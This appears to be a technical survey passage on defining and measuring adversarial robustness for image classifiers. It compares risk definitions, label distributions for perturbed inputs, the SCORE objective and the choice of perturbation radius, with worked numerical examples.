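Robust accuracy hides what the first column shows, because it gives full credit to a model that misses the change from horse to deer and takes credit away from a model that notices it. Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, neither model gains or loses credit. The definition therefore no longer penalises a model for being right, but it cannot be used to detect a model that ignores real changes. Both models in the two-bit example have zero adversarial risk under this definition, and only their ordinary error distinguishes them.

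The last column matters when there are more than two classes. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* describes Suggala and colleagues' definition as requiring f(x') to differ from both O(x) and O(x'). With two classes, this is equivalent to the original formula, since a prediction can differ from both labels only if they are the same. With ten classes, this version would count "truck" as an error, but the original formula would not. Counting it seems better if the evaluator has labels for the altered pictures, because "truck" is wrong for both the original picture and the altered one.

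### The cost of needing O(x')

Error-region risk gives the most sensible results in the table, but it requires the true label of every input an attacker might produce. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, say that it typically can't be measured for that reason and use the corrupted-instance definition instead. Suggala and colleagues' definition has the same problem, since someone must establish that the perturbation did not change the class.

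More ordinary data may not help. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every input are always equal. The true class might be the value of the first bit or the value of the second, and no number of examples can distinguish between these two rules. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, so any model is wrong about it under one of them. Every model therefore has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 under one of the two rules, even if its ordinary error is zero. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to show that, without assumptions about the distribution, no algorithm can learn any non-trivial class of rules robustly in this sense, even against an attacker who flips a single bit.

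One remedy is to ask for labels near the training inputs. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies two ways to do this. If the learner can request the label of one nearby point at a time, the number of examples and requests needed to learn conjunctions on uniformly random inputs still grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can flip. A stronger oracle takes the current model and a training input, and either confirms that the model is right throughout the ball around that input or returns a point where it is wrong. This makes robust learning possible for several classes of rules, provided that the ball is as large as the attacker's. With a smaller ball, robust learning without assumptions about the distribution remains impossible for many classes. For someone with a limited labelling budget, this is a reason to search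 for likely disagreements between model and oracle rather than label random neighbours. The stronger oracle can only be approximated, however, because no panel can confirm that a model is right about every image in a ball.

Balcan and colleagues instead work out when the missing label can be deduced from the training data. They assume that the true classifier belongs to a given family. Any member of the family that fits all the training data could then be the true one, and if all these candidates agree about x', their shared answer must be correct. For error-region risk, agreement at x' is enough for a guarantee. For corrupted-instance risk, the candidates must all give the same single class throughout a ball around x'. The regions of agreement can be large for linear classifiers on well-behaved distributions. A family as flexible as large neural networks would probably contain candidates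 that disagree about most perturbed photographs, so people would probably still have to label them.

Error-region risk can be high even when every label is correct. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* proves that if any classifier is wrong on 1% of uniformly random 10,000-bit inputs, an attacker can raise its risk to 50% by flipping about 117 bits. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend this kind of result to many other distributions in which most inputs lie close to any set of substantial size. Nobody has shown that photographs are distributed this way. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that such bounds ignore the labels. They found that labels are much more uncertain in the error regions of leading image models than in random sets of inputs, and they adjusted their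 estimates of achievable robustness accordingly.

### The cost of using O(x)

Corrupted-instance risk is popular because it needs only the labels that a dataset already has, but the best model by this measure may not be the most accurate one. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, note that the classifier with the lowest such risk can differ considerably from the Bayes classifier, and that in the cases they solve exactly, its boundary can be sensitive to the perturbation radius. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* describes the extreme case, in which the radius is so large that the ball covers every possible input. The model with the lowest corrupted-instance risk then gives the same answer everywhere, whereas the model with the lowest error-region risk is the true labeling function.

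The damage can also increase abruptly as the radius grows. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, construct distributions on which a radius only slightly too large makes the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk disagree with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs. They also prove a result that replaces the strict margin condition with a margin rate, the probability of drawing an input within distance ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary. If this rate is 1%, the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk has an ordinary error at most one percentage point above the optimum.

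They propose to fix this by letting the radius vary from input to input. A model must classify x correctly and give the same answer throughout the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier's answer is constant. Because the Bayes classifier is unknown, they instead measure how far each training input is from the nearest one of another class and require a constant answer within at most half that distance. Balls around inputs of different classes then never overlap.

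In the earlier number-line example, where the true class changes at zero and the inputs are 0.5 and −0.5, this gives each input a radius of 0.5 instead of 1. The perfect classifier, which scored 0% before, now scores 100%. If the second input is −2 instead, the radius becomes 1.25, and the ball around 0.5 reaches down to −0.75, which is in class 0. The rule prevents contradictions between training inputs, but it does not guarantee that the copied labels are true. Like Suggala and colleagues' definition, it also does not penalize a model whose prediction stays the same after the true class changes.

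Most later work has kept the same choice of label and changed how the errors are combined. Wang and colleagues average the error over random perturbations instead of using the worst one. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) compares six measures of robustness, including accuracy under attack, certified accuracy and limits on the share of random perturbations that cause errors. All six score the prediction against the original label, as do the 2026 proofs by Morris and colleagues. Work that does change the comparison includes SCORE, a training objective that compares whole label distributions at x', and the consistent attacks of Vilucchio and colleagues.

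### Matching the definition to the purpose

Error-region risk is the right measure when someone will act on the perturbed input as it stands and an oracle can label it. Two examples are detecting malware and reading a cheque whose digit has changed on the paper. If labelling every attacked input is impractical, the evaluator can label a random sample and use it to estimate how often the inherited label is wrong.

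Corrupted-instance risk fits questions about the source of the input, such as whether the patient behind an edited scan has a tumour. If labels are assigned by origin, error-region risk gives the same number. Corrupted-instance risk is also a reasonable substitute for scoring against labels assigned by appearance if the radius is too small to change the class of more than a few inputs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* similarly recommends corrupted-instance risk where the classes are well separated and error-region risk where many inputs lie near the boundary. It gives CIFAR-10 as an example of the first case and MNIST, where a 3 can easily become an 8, as an example of the second. However, the separation of boats from dogs is little evidence that cats are well separated from dogs, and the radius matters as much as the dataset.

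Prediction-change risk needs no labels, so it can be used to monitor a deployed model on unlabelled inputs. It measures only whether the output is stable. As Wang and colleagues point out, a network that always makes the same wrong prediction has a low prediction-change risk, so the risk means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Suggala and colleagues' definition is useful for comparing defences because it separates the errors an attacker causes from ordinary mistakes and from real changes of class. Evaluations that use it should also report the ordinary error and, if ignoring a real change of class would be dangerous, the results of a separate test on class-changing perturbations.

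In some applications the evaluator should also restrict who attacks. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a lender whose qualified applicants have no reason to alter their applications. Their incentive-aware loss perturbs only the inputs whose true label is "refuse" and scores the prediction against that original label. The original label is still right if the applicant has only disguised a bad credit record. But if the applicant has paid off a debt, the true label may have changed to "approve", and the lender should score the prediction against the new label.

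## Defining a label distribution for a perturbed input

Up to this point every input has had exactly one correct class, but many inputs have several plausible ones. A blurred photograph may show a cat or a dog, and two patients with identical test results may turn out to have different diseases. A label distribution can describe such inputs, but for a perturbed input x' researchers use the term for three quantities that can differ widely:

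- The natural distribution is how often each class would accompany x' if there were no attacker. It needs some extension to cover inputs that never arise naturally.
- The vote shares are the fractions of human labellers who choose each class when they look at x'.
- The attack-aware distribution gives the probabilities for the label of the original input, given that x' is what arrived and that an attacker was at work.

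*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) uses X for the original input and X' for the possibly attacked input that the classifier receives. The natural distribution is P(Y | X = x') and the attack-aware distribution is P(Y | X' = x'). Only the attack-aware distribution requires a model of how the attacker changes inputs.

### One input, several answers

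Take the number line again, but let the label depend partly on chance:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

Half the inputs are at 0.5, where class 1 has probability 0.73, and half are at −0.5, where it has probability 0.27. An attacker moves every input at 0.5 to −0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so the classifier always receives −0.5.

A moved input takes its label from the original at 0.5, so its inherited distribution gives class 1 a probability of 0.73. The natural distribution at −0.5 gives class 1 a probability of 0.27. Someone who knows about the attacker but sees only −0.5 cannot tell whether the input started there or at 0.5. Both origins are equally likely, so the probability that the original's label is 1 is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.50.

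Vote shares depend on how labellers turn probabilities into answers. If 50 labellers know the formula and each picks the more probable class, all 50 choose class 0. The share for class 1 would be near 0.27 only if each labeller chose at random in proportion to the probabilities.

| Quantity for a moved input | Probability or share of class 1 |
|---|---|
| Inherited from the original | 0.73 |
| Natural distribution at x' | 0.27 |
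| Attack-aware distribution | 0.50 |
| Vote share, if everyone picks the likelier class | 0 |

### Extending the natural distribution beyond the data

The natural distribution is easy to find here because unattacked inputs also occur at −0.5. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), like Suggala and colleagues, do not count a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the true class, which they take to be the most probable class at x'. They apply this definition only where x' has a positive probability, as −0.5 does here, and leave the general case to later work.

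Most perturbed photographs don't meet that condition. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds a ground-truth classifier to handle them, much like Tramèr and colleagues' oracle. This classifier assigns x' a class but gives no probabilities.

Probabilities are harder to extend than classes. In the worked example, the data determine the probability of class 1 only at 0.5 and −0.5, and a straight line through those two values fits the data just as well as the curve. At x = 1, the line gives 0.96 and the curve gives 0.88. Class 1 is more likely under both, but more examples at 0.5 and −0.5 could never show which probability is right. Anyone who writes P(Y | X = x') for a perturbed photograph is likewise assuming how probabilities extend to inputs outside the data.

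### What vote shares measure

The best-known vote shares for images come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset that *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced. It contains more than 500,000 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 50 per image. These shares are not necessarily natural probabilities.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, describe a way to check whether vote shares match the true class probabilities. With two classes, the lowest error any classifier can reach is the smaller class probability at each input, averaged over all inputs. When they used the CIFAR-10H vote shares as those probabilities, the estimated minimum was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer. No classifier can have an error below the true minimum, so the shares must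 overstate the uncertainty in the original labels.

Too few votes per image would not explain this, because Ushio and colleagues prove that a limited number of votes makes the estimate too low on average, by less than 0.3 percentage points for this dataset. They point instead to a difference in what the labellers saw. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for each class name, shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and then had people filter out mistakes. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken pictures. The original labels therefore depend partly on where each picture came from, while the votes are based on what is still visible. Like the CIFAR-10H labellers, people who label a perturbed image may be missing some of the evidence.

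Calibrating the shares is not enough to fix the problem. Probabilities are calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive a probability of 0.7 for a class, 70% belong to it, and likewise for every other value. In the worked example without the attacker, assigning every input a probability of 0.5 gives calibrated probabilities, because half of all inputs belong to class 1. Yet the lowest possible error calculated from these probabilities is 50%, when the true figure is 27%.

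Another option is to ask each person how sure they are. In the worked example, labellers who knew the formula would each report 0.27, whereas their votes gave 0. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collected such reports for subsets of MNIST and of a synthetic digit dataset. Models trained on these labels reproduced human uncertainty better than models trained on single classes, and notably better than those trained on synthetic distributions. A distribution generated by an algorithm therefore cannot readily replace a human one.

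### What the original's label probably was

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, estimate the attack-aware distribution by averaging over the inputs that x' might have come from:

$$P(Y = y \mid X' = x') = \sum_x P(Y = y \mid X = x)\, P(X = x \mid X' = x')$$

The last factor is the difficult one. A crude choice is to treat every input within some distance of x' as an equally likely original. Gallego and colleagues prefer to simulate the attacker. They sample a possible original and possible aims and beliefs for the attacker, compute the altered input that such an attacker would choose, and keep the original if that altered input is close enough to x'.

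The answer depends heavily on the attacker. In the worked example with no attacker, the probability that an input observed at −0.5 had the label 1 is 0.27. If the attacker moves a randomly chosen share of the inputs at 0.5, the probability rises to 0.31 for a share of 10%, 0.42 for 50%, and 0.50 for 100%.

The averaging formula also assumes that the attacker's choice depends only on x, not also on the label. Suppose the attacker moves only the inputs at 0.5 whose label is 1, as a malware author disguises only malicious files. The correct probability at −0.5 is then 0.58, but the formula gives 0.46, which favours the wrong class. Gallego and colleagues' simulated attacker alters only inputs from certain classes, so their average is an approximation unless x nearly determines the label.

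A defender who knows only the radius can prepare for the worst case. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) computes the best probabilities a two-class model can output when it is scored on the original's label. The paper links two examples of different classes if the attacker can move both to the same point. At the shared point, the model has to divide a total probability of 1 between the two labels. If every example of one class is linked to every example of the other, the best output is the frequency of each class. In the worked example with a radius of 1, all such pairs are linked and half of the labels are 1, so the best output is again 0.50.

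The natural and attack-aware distributions can put nearly all their probability on different labels. Stutz and colleagues discuss a dataset from Tsipras and colleagues with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. One feature equals y with probability 0.9, and another follows a normal distribution with mean 3y and variance 1. An attacker changes an input of class 1 from (−1, 3) to (−1, −3). The natural distribution at (−1, −3) favours class −1 by roughly 600 million to one. But if the attacker always lowers the second feature by 6 for class 1 and raises it by 6 for class −1, an input received as (−1, −3) almost certainly came from class 1. A classifier designed for that attacker would misclassify nearly every unattacked input.

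Tsipras and colleagues used the dataset to argue that accuracy and robustness conflict. Stutz and colleagues question that conclusion for much the same reasons as Suggala and colleagues, but accept that another definition could lead to a different conclusion.

Some tasks do need the original input's label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an altered stop sign. If the car discards the image, it fails to stop. Stopping whenever it detects an attack is also dangerous, because the original sign may have shown a speed limit. The paper's method attacks the altered image again until the model's prediction changes, and takes the new prediction as the original label. It treats every input as attacked and leaves detection to a separate system. A perfect detector would also help in the worked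 example, by replacing the single figure of 0.50 with 0.73 for moved inputs and 0.27 for the rest.

### Measuring the mismatch

The total variation distance measures how far apart two label distributions P and Q are:

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no class in common. For a moved input, the distance between the inherited and natural distributions is ½(|0.73 − 0.27| + |0.27 − 0.73|) = 0.46. The distance between the inherited and attack-aware distributions is 0.23, so the size of the mismatch depends on which distribution we treat as true.

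Dong and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the share of wrong labels is at least the average of this distance between the assigned and true distributions. If the natural distribution is the true one, at least 46% of the moved inputs therefore have a wrong label. The share rises to 61% if the true labels are drawn independently of the inherited ones.

A perturbation can make some labels wrong without changing the most probable class. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a group of identical inputs belong to one class with certainty, and an attack lowers that class's probability to 90%. If the perturbed inputs all keep the old label, about 10% of the labels are wrong.

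They also prove a lower bound on the distance for a single-step attack that follows the gradient of the true distribution. For small radii and moderate curvature, the bound grows with the radius and with the uncertainty of the original label. If the original label is certain, the bound is zero or negative, so it is uninformative.

### An error that compares distributions at the same input

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, change the distribution against which the model is scored. Write p(·|x) for the natural distribution, p_θ(·|x) for the model's prediction, and D for some measure of the difference between two distributions. The usual error and their Self-Consistent Robust Error (SCORE) are

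$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{usual}}(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(p(\cdot|x),\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big] \\
R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(p(\cdot|x'),\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The formulas differ only in the first argument of D. The usual error pulls the prediction at x' toward the distribution at x, which is 0.73 for a moved input, while SCORE pulls it toward the distribution at x', which is 0.27. Both use the worst permitted input, which under SCORE is the one where the model's prediction is furthest from the true label distribution at that same input.

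Pang and colleagues first define both errors with the KL divergence, which measures the extra loss from predicting p_θ when the labels follow p. The total variation distance is easier to check by hand and leads to the same conclusion below.

### Why the true distribution loses under the usual error

Suppose the model has learned the natural distribution perfectly, so p_θ = p. Its SCORE is zero, the lowest possible value. Its usual error is

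$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(p(\cdot|x),\, p(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

The constant C measures how much the true distribution varies within the radius. Whenever the distribution varies, the perfect model has a positive usual error, and another model may have a lower one.

In the worked example with a radius of 1, one does. The point −0.5 is within reach of both inputs, so the usual error asks for a prediction of 0.73 there on account of one input and 0.27 on account of the other. Whatever the model predicts, its average distance from these two targets is at least 0.23. A model that outputs 0.5 everywhere reaches that minimum, so it is optimal:

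| Model | Usual error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every input | 0.23 | 0.45 |

With the KL divergence, the usual error is 0.46 for the true distribution and 0.11 for the constant model. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that the true distribution is not optimally robust when measured against itself. They suspect this is one essential reason why robust training lowers accuracy. They consider it reasonable to assume that the most probable class stays the same within the radius, but the usual error requires the entire distribution to stay the same.

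The paradox disappears when C is zero. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that, with unlimited data, ordinary and robust training then have the same optimum. Vilucchio and colleagues create this situation by restricting the attacker. When labels are random, their consistent attacks must leave P(Y | x) unchanged, so the usual error and SCORE are identical. The restriction is severe. On the number line, the probability of class 1 rises steadily with x, so a consistent attacker could not move any input.

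Pang and colleagues show that, for a small radius ε and under an assumption about which probabilities the model underestimates, SCORE is approximately the ordinary error plus a penalty proportional to ε. The penalty measures the difference between the gradients of the true and predicted probabilities. A model with a low SCORE must therefore change its prediction at the right rate as the input changes, whereas the usual robust error favours a prediction that does not change.

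### Bounds between the two errors

If D is a distance, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then every model satisfies

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

The proof applies the triangle inequality three times to the distributions p(·|x), p(·|x') and p_θ(·|x'). The distance from p(·|x') to p_θ(·|x') is at most the distance from p(·|x') to p(·|x) plus the distance from p(·|x) to p_θ(·|x'). Maximizing each term over x' and averaging over x gives the upper bound. The same argument for the other two sides of the triangle gives R_usual ≤ R_SCORE + C and C ≤ R_usual + R_SCORE, which together give the lower bound.

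For the constant model above, the bounds place SCORE between 0.23 and 0.69, and its actual value is 0.45. More generally, lowering a large usual error lowers the highest possible SCORE, but once the usual error is below C, lowering it further raises the lowest possible SCORE. A model with a usual error of zero would have a SCORE of C. SCORE can be zero only if the usual error equals C, but it could then be anywhere from 0 to 2C.

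The KL divergence is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality, so these bounds do not apply to it directly. Pang and colleagues derive a looser bound, under which SCORE measured by the sum of absolute differences lies within √(2R_usual) of the corresponding C.

### The toy experiments

Pang and colleagues tested the theory on a one-dimensional problem with two classes, a radius of 1 and a known true distribution. They trained a small network on 60,000 examples for 500 steps. The network's predictions nearly converged to the true distribution with SCORE, but did not converge to it with the usual error. Pang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap with SCORE to the network's limited capacity.

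In another run they minimised the usual error, using the ℓ2 distance between distributions, and tracked SCORE during training. The constant C was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 steps. When the usual error reached about 0.12, SCORE began to rise while the usual error kept falling. The bounds allow this but do not require it, because at that point they only restrict SCORE to between 0 and 0.24. The experiment therefore adds some evidence that C is a natural place to stop training. With the KL divergence, SCORE also began to rise when the usual error came close to the C for that measure.

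Pang and colleagues suggest that the same process could explain why test robustness often declines late in adversarial training, but they do not consider the explanation conclusive. Both runs used the same simple distribution, and neither shows how closely the turning point would follow C on images.

### What SCORE leaves unsolved

For real data, nobody knows the true distribution at x', so SCORE and C can't be computed. A practitioner who sees the usual error fall therefore can't tell when it has reached C. For perturbed photographs, SCORE and C also depend on how one extends the natural distribution beyond the data.

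Minimising SCORE directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change with each pixel. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy to train on. They minimise the upper bound instead, which they can do without knowing C because C does not depend on the model. They train with the usual error and replace the KL divergence with a squared difference. This improved their results on CIFAR-10, but it still scores x' against the label of x, so the paradox remains in the objective they minimise. In the worked example, the upper bound with the total variation distance would still be lower for the constant model than for the true distribution.

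For testing, Pang and colleagues replace each distribution with its most probable class. SCORE then becomes the error-region risk, with that class as the true label, and the usual error becomes the corrupted-instance risk. They keep the standard test, relying on the label-preservation assumption, which makes the two risks equal. The assumption fails in the worked example because the most probable class at 0.5 differs from the one at −0.5.

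## Checking whether a permitted perturbation can change the class

An inherited label is safe when no permitted perturbation can move the input into another class. This depends on how far the input lies from the nearest input of a different class. Tramèr and colleagues define that distance as the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\big\{\, \|\delta\| \;:\; O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \,\big\}$$

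Here y is the label of x and ⊥ is the garbage class. If the radius ε is below ε*(x), no permitted perturbation gives x a class other than y or ⊥. On the number line with a boundary at zero, ε* is 0.5 for the input 0.5 and 3 for the input 3.

Unreadable or blurred images do not count as class changes, so a perturbation smaller than ε*(x) can still produce an image that should not be given a confident label. Anyone checking a radius should record such images separately.

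### What goes wrong on each side of ε*(x)

If the radius is below ε*(x), robust training doesn't constrain the model's predictions beyond that radius, so they may change under larger perturbations that leave the class the same. If the radius is above ε*(x), some permitted inputs belong to another class, and training with inherited labels teaches the model to keep its prediction when the class has changed.

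For many images, no radius avoids both failures. The pineapple and the random noise that Tramèr and colleagues applied to the goldfinch photograph both have an ℓ2 size of 19, though the noise is practically invisible. A radius of 18 allows the model to misclassify the noisy goldfinch, and a radius of 20 requires it to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. They repeated this with a hermit crab and a strawberry at a size of 22. They expect the problem in any image dataset with small objects, because a small ℓ2 change is enough to cover a small object.

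The ℓ∞ norm has the same weakness. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) changed a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours left it a rose hip, but the fourth change turned it into an image of another class.

### Why a better distance is hard to find

The obvious response is to measure perturbations with a distance that matches what people see. Tramèr and colleagues say that a distance agrees with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Formally, whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

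$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)$$

Ordinary distance on the number line fails this test. The input 0.5 is 2.5 away from 3, which has the same class, but only 0.6 away from −0.1, which has a different class. Real datasets can fail it too. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses "misalignment" for datasets in which an example is closer to an example from another class than to its own class.

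Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that passes the test is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With such a distance, someone could classify every image correctly using one labelled example from each class, say one cat, one horse and one truck. Each new image would get the class of the example nearest to it. If the new image is a horse, the horse example is by definition the nearest, because it is the only example of the same class.

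Conversely, a perfect classifier defines a distance that agrees with the oracle. The distance between two inputs is 0 if the classifier gives them the same class and 1 otherwise.

The result rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but an imperfect one may still be useful. The definition requires every horse, in every pose, to be closer to a given horse than anything that isn't a horse. Someone choosing a perturbation limit only needs a threshold that excludes class changes and admits the harmless changes that matter in the application.

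### What the gaps between classes in a dataset show

The simplest measurement is the distance between images that already have different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed it exactly for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes. All values are ℓ∞ distances.

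| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual radius | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. Every distance in the table is more than twice the usual radius, so the balls around differently labelled images never overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that if whole classes are separated in this way, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at that radius. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member. They conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on such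 data.

This shows that the inherited labels are consistent with one another, but not that they are true. On the number line, for example, the balls around 0.5 and −2 can be disjoint even when the one around 0.5 crosses zero. A test image's distance to the nearest image of another class is an upper limit on ε*, because that image is itself a class-changing perturbation, but justifying an inherited label requires a lower limit.

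The distances even imply that some fairly small perturbations are unsafe. The point halfway between the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.106, or about 27/255, from each of them. If people can assign a class to this halfway image, that class must differ from the class of at least one of the originals, so ε* is at most about 27/255 for that original. If people can't assign it a class, the inherited label is still unjustified.

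On MNIST, balls of radius 0.3 do not overlap, since twice 0.3 is less than 0.737. Nevertheless, human labellers agreed on a new digit for 21 of 100 images that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that radius.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than full distributions, but argue that any natural images of different classes that are closer than this are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is reasonable for natural images, but an attacker can construct images that no camera would produce. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) claims too much when it interprets the gap as a minimum distance between real-world objects of different classes. More measurements of the same kind do not help. *OCCAM* (2024) found gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet under several norms and in the internal features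 of three networks, but these are also distances between existing images.

Searches near an original image have found images that people assign to a different class. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to alter images and asked people online to sort the results into nine categories. When the changes had an ℓ2 norm of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. Small changes designed with ordinary networks had very little effect on people's answers.

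*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) also gives a general mathematical reason to expect such images. It proves that, however all possible n-by-n images are divided into classes, including by a human oracle, a perturbation of ℓ2 size proportional to √n can change the class of all but a tiny fraction of the images in every class but one. The largest possible ℓ2 distance between two greyscale images is n, so this change is comparatively small for large images. The fraction is taken over all possible images, most of which look like static, so photographs could be among the exceptions. For the ℓ∞ norm, the bound does not shrink relative to the full brightness range as images get larger, so it gives little information about a radius such as 8/255.

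Measuring gaps is still worthwhile, because a small gap is conclusive evidence that a permitted perturbation can change the class. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found that five contained nearly identical examples with different labels. In the worst case, 32% of the examples had to be removed to separate the classes. For these nearly identical examples, even a tiny radius permits a perturbation that reaches a different label.

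### How a model can score well at too large a radius

Good test results may not rule out an excessive training radius. Tramèr and colleagues show why, using a dataset with an overly robust feature, which predicts the label in the dataset and persists under perturbations large enough to change the true class.

Each input starts with a fair coin toss z, which is +1 or −1. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and the oracle's class is the sign of x₁. The second feature x₂ equals z or −z, and many other features are mostly noise. Across all inputs, x₂ is almost unrelated to the class. But Tramèr and colleagues suppose that the people who assemble the dataset remove unusual inputs, so that x₂ equals z in nearly all of the remaining ones, say 99%.

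An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99 can always change the sign of x₁, and therefore the true class, because x₁ is only 0.5 from zero. The attacker can't change the sign of x₂, which is 1 from zero. Leaving aside rare labelling mistakes, two simple classifiers then perform as follows:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unmodified inputs | Robust accuracy with inherited labels | Worst-case agreement with the oracle under attack |
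|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The second classifier scores much better on the standard test, although it ignores the one feature that determines the class. No test input reveals the problem, because x₁ and x₂ almost never disagree in the dataset. This can happen because the gap between the classes is wide enough for a model to fit every inherited label at the larger radius without contradiction.

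The same dataset also shows the failure on the other side of ε*. When some of the data is mislabelled, the most accurate classifier combines all the features. An attacker can defeat it by changing the many noisy features by far less than the 0.5 needed to change the class.

MNIST appears to contain overly robust features. One example, from Tramèr and colleagues, is the number of pixels above half brightness. This number should be of little use for telling whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive of that class, even after perturbations of 0.4. They tried rotating and shifting the digits slightly during training to stop models from relying on such features. High robust accuracy at large radii became harder to achieve, and the models agreed with people more often on the class-changing images. Models trained at large radii still did worse on those images than a model with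 no robust training.

### Using a smaller radius

Reducing ε is the easiest remedy, and it often improves accuracy on unmodified images as well. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports that standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 81.1% accuracy on unmodified images at ε = 8/255 and 64.9% at 16/255. More recent methods also lose accuracy as ε grows. For the training method in *SORA* (2026), the corresponding accuracy was 87.9% at 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255 and 67.7% at 16/255.

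Such a drop, which Addepalli and colleagues attribute to conflicting labels, does not prove that the larger radius changes the class, because accuracy can fall even when every label is correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this with linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. In a simple case of their problem, the true output equals the first of two features, and the original training data contain no information about either. A method that prefers small weights gives both features a weight of 0. If one correctly labelled point where both features are 1 is added, the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. When the features are uncorrelated and have mean squares λ₁ and λ₂, the average squared error changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, which is an increase whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial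 Training Can Hurt Generalization* found that the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. A fall in accuracy is therefore a reason to inspect the perturbed images, but checking whether the class has changed still requires looking at them.

A small radius also protects against fewer perturbations. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave the model's prediction unchanged, and leaves open whether robustness at small radii carries over to them. It does not seem to on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained at radii below 0.1 missed more class changes than an undefended model.

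### Setting a radius for each input

ε* varies between inputs, so a single radius will be too large for some and needlessly small for others. Differences in contrast probably cause some of this variation. In the CIFAR-10 and SVHN images that Addepalli and colleagues inspected, high-contrast images kept their class at large radii, while low-contrast images lost theirs at smaller ones.

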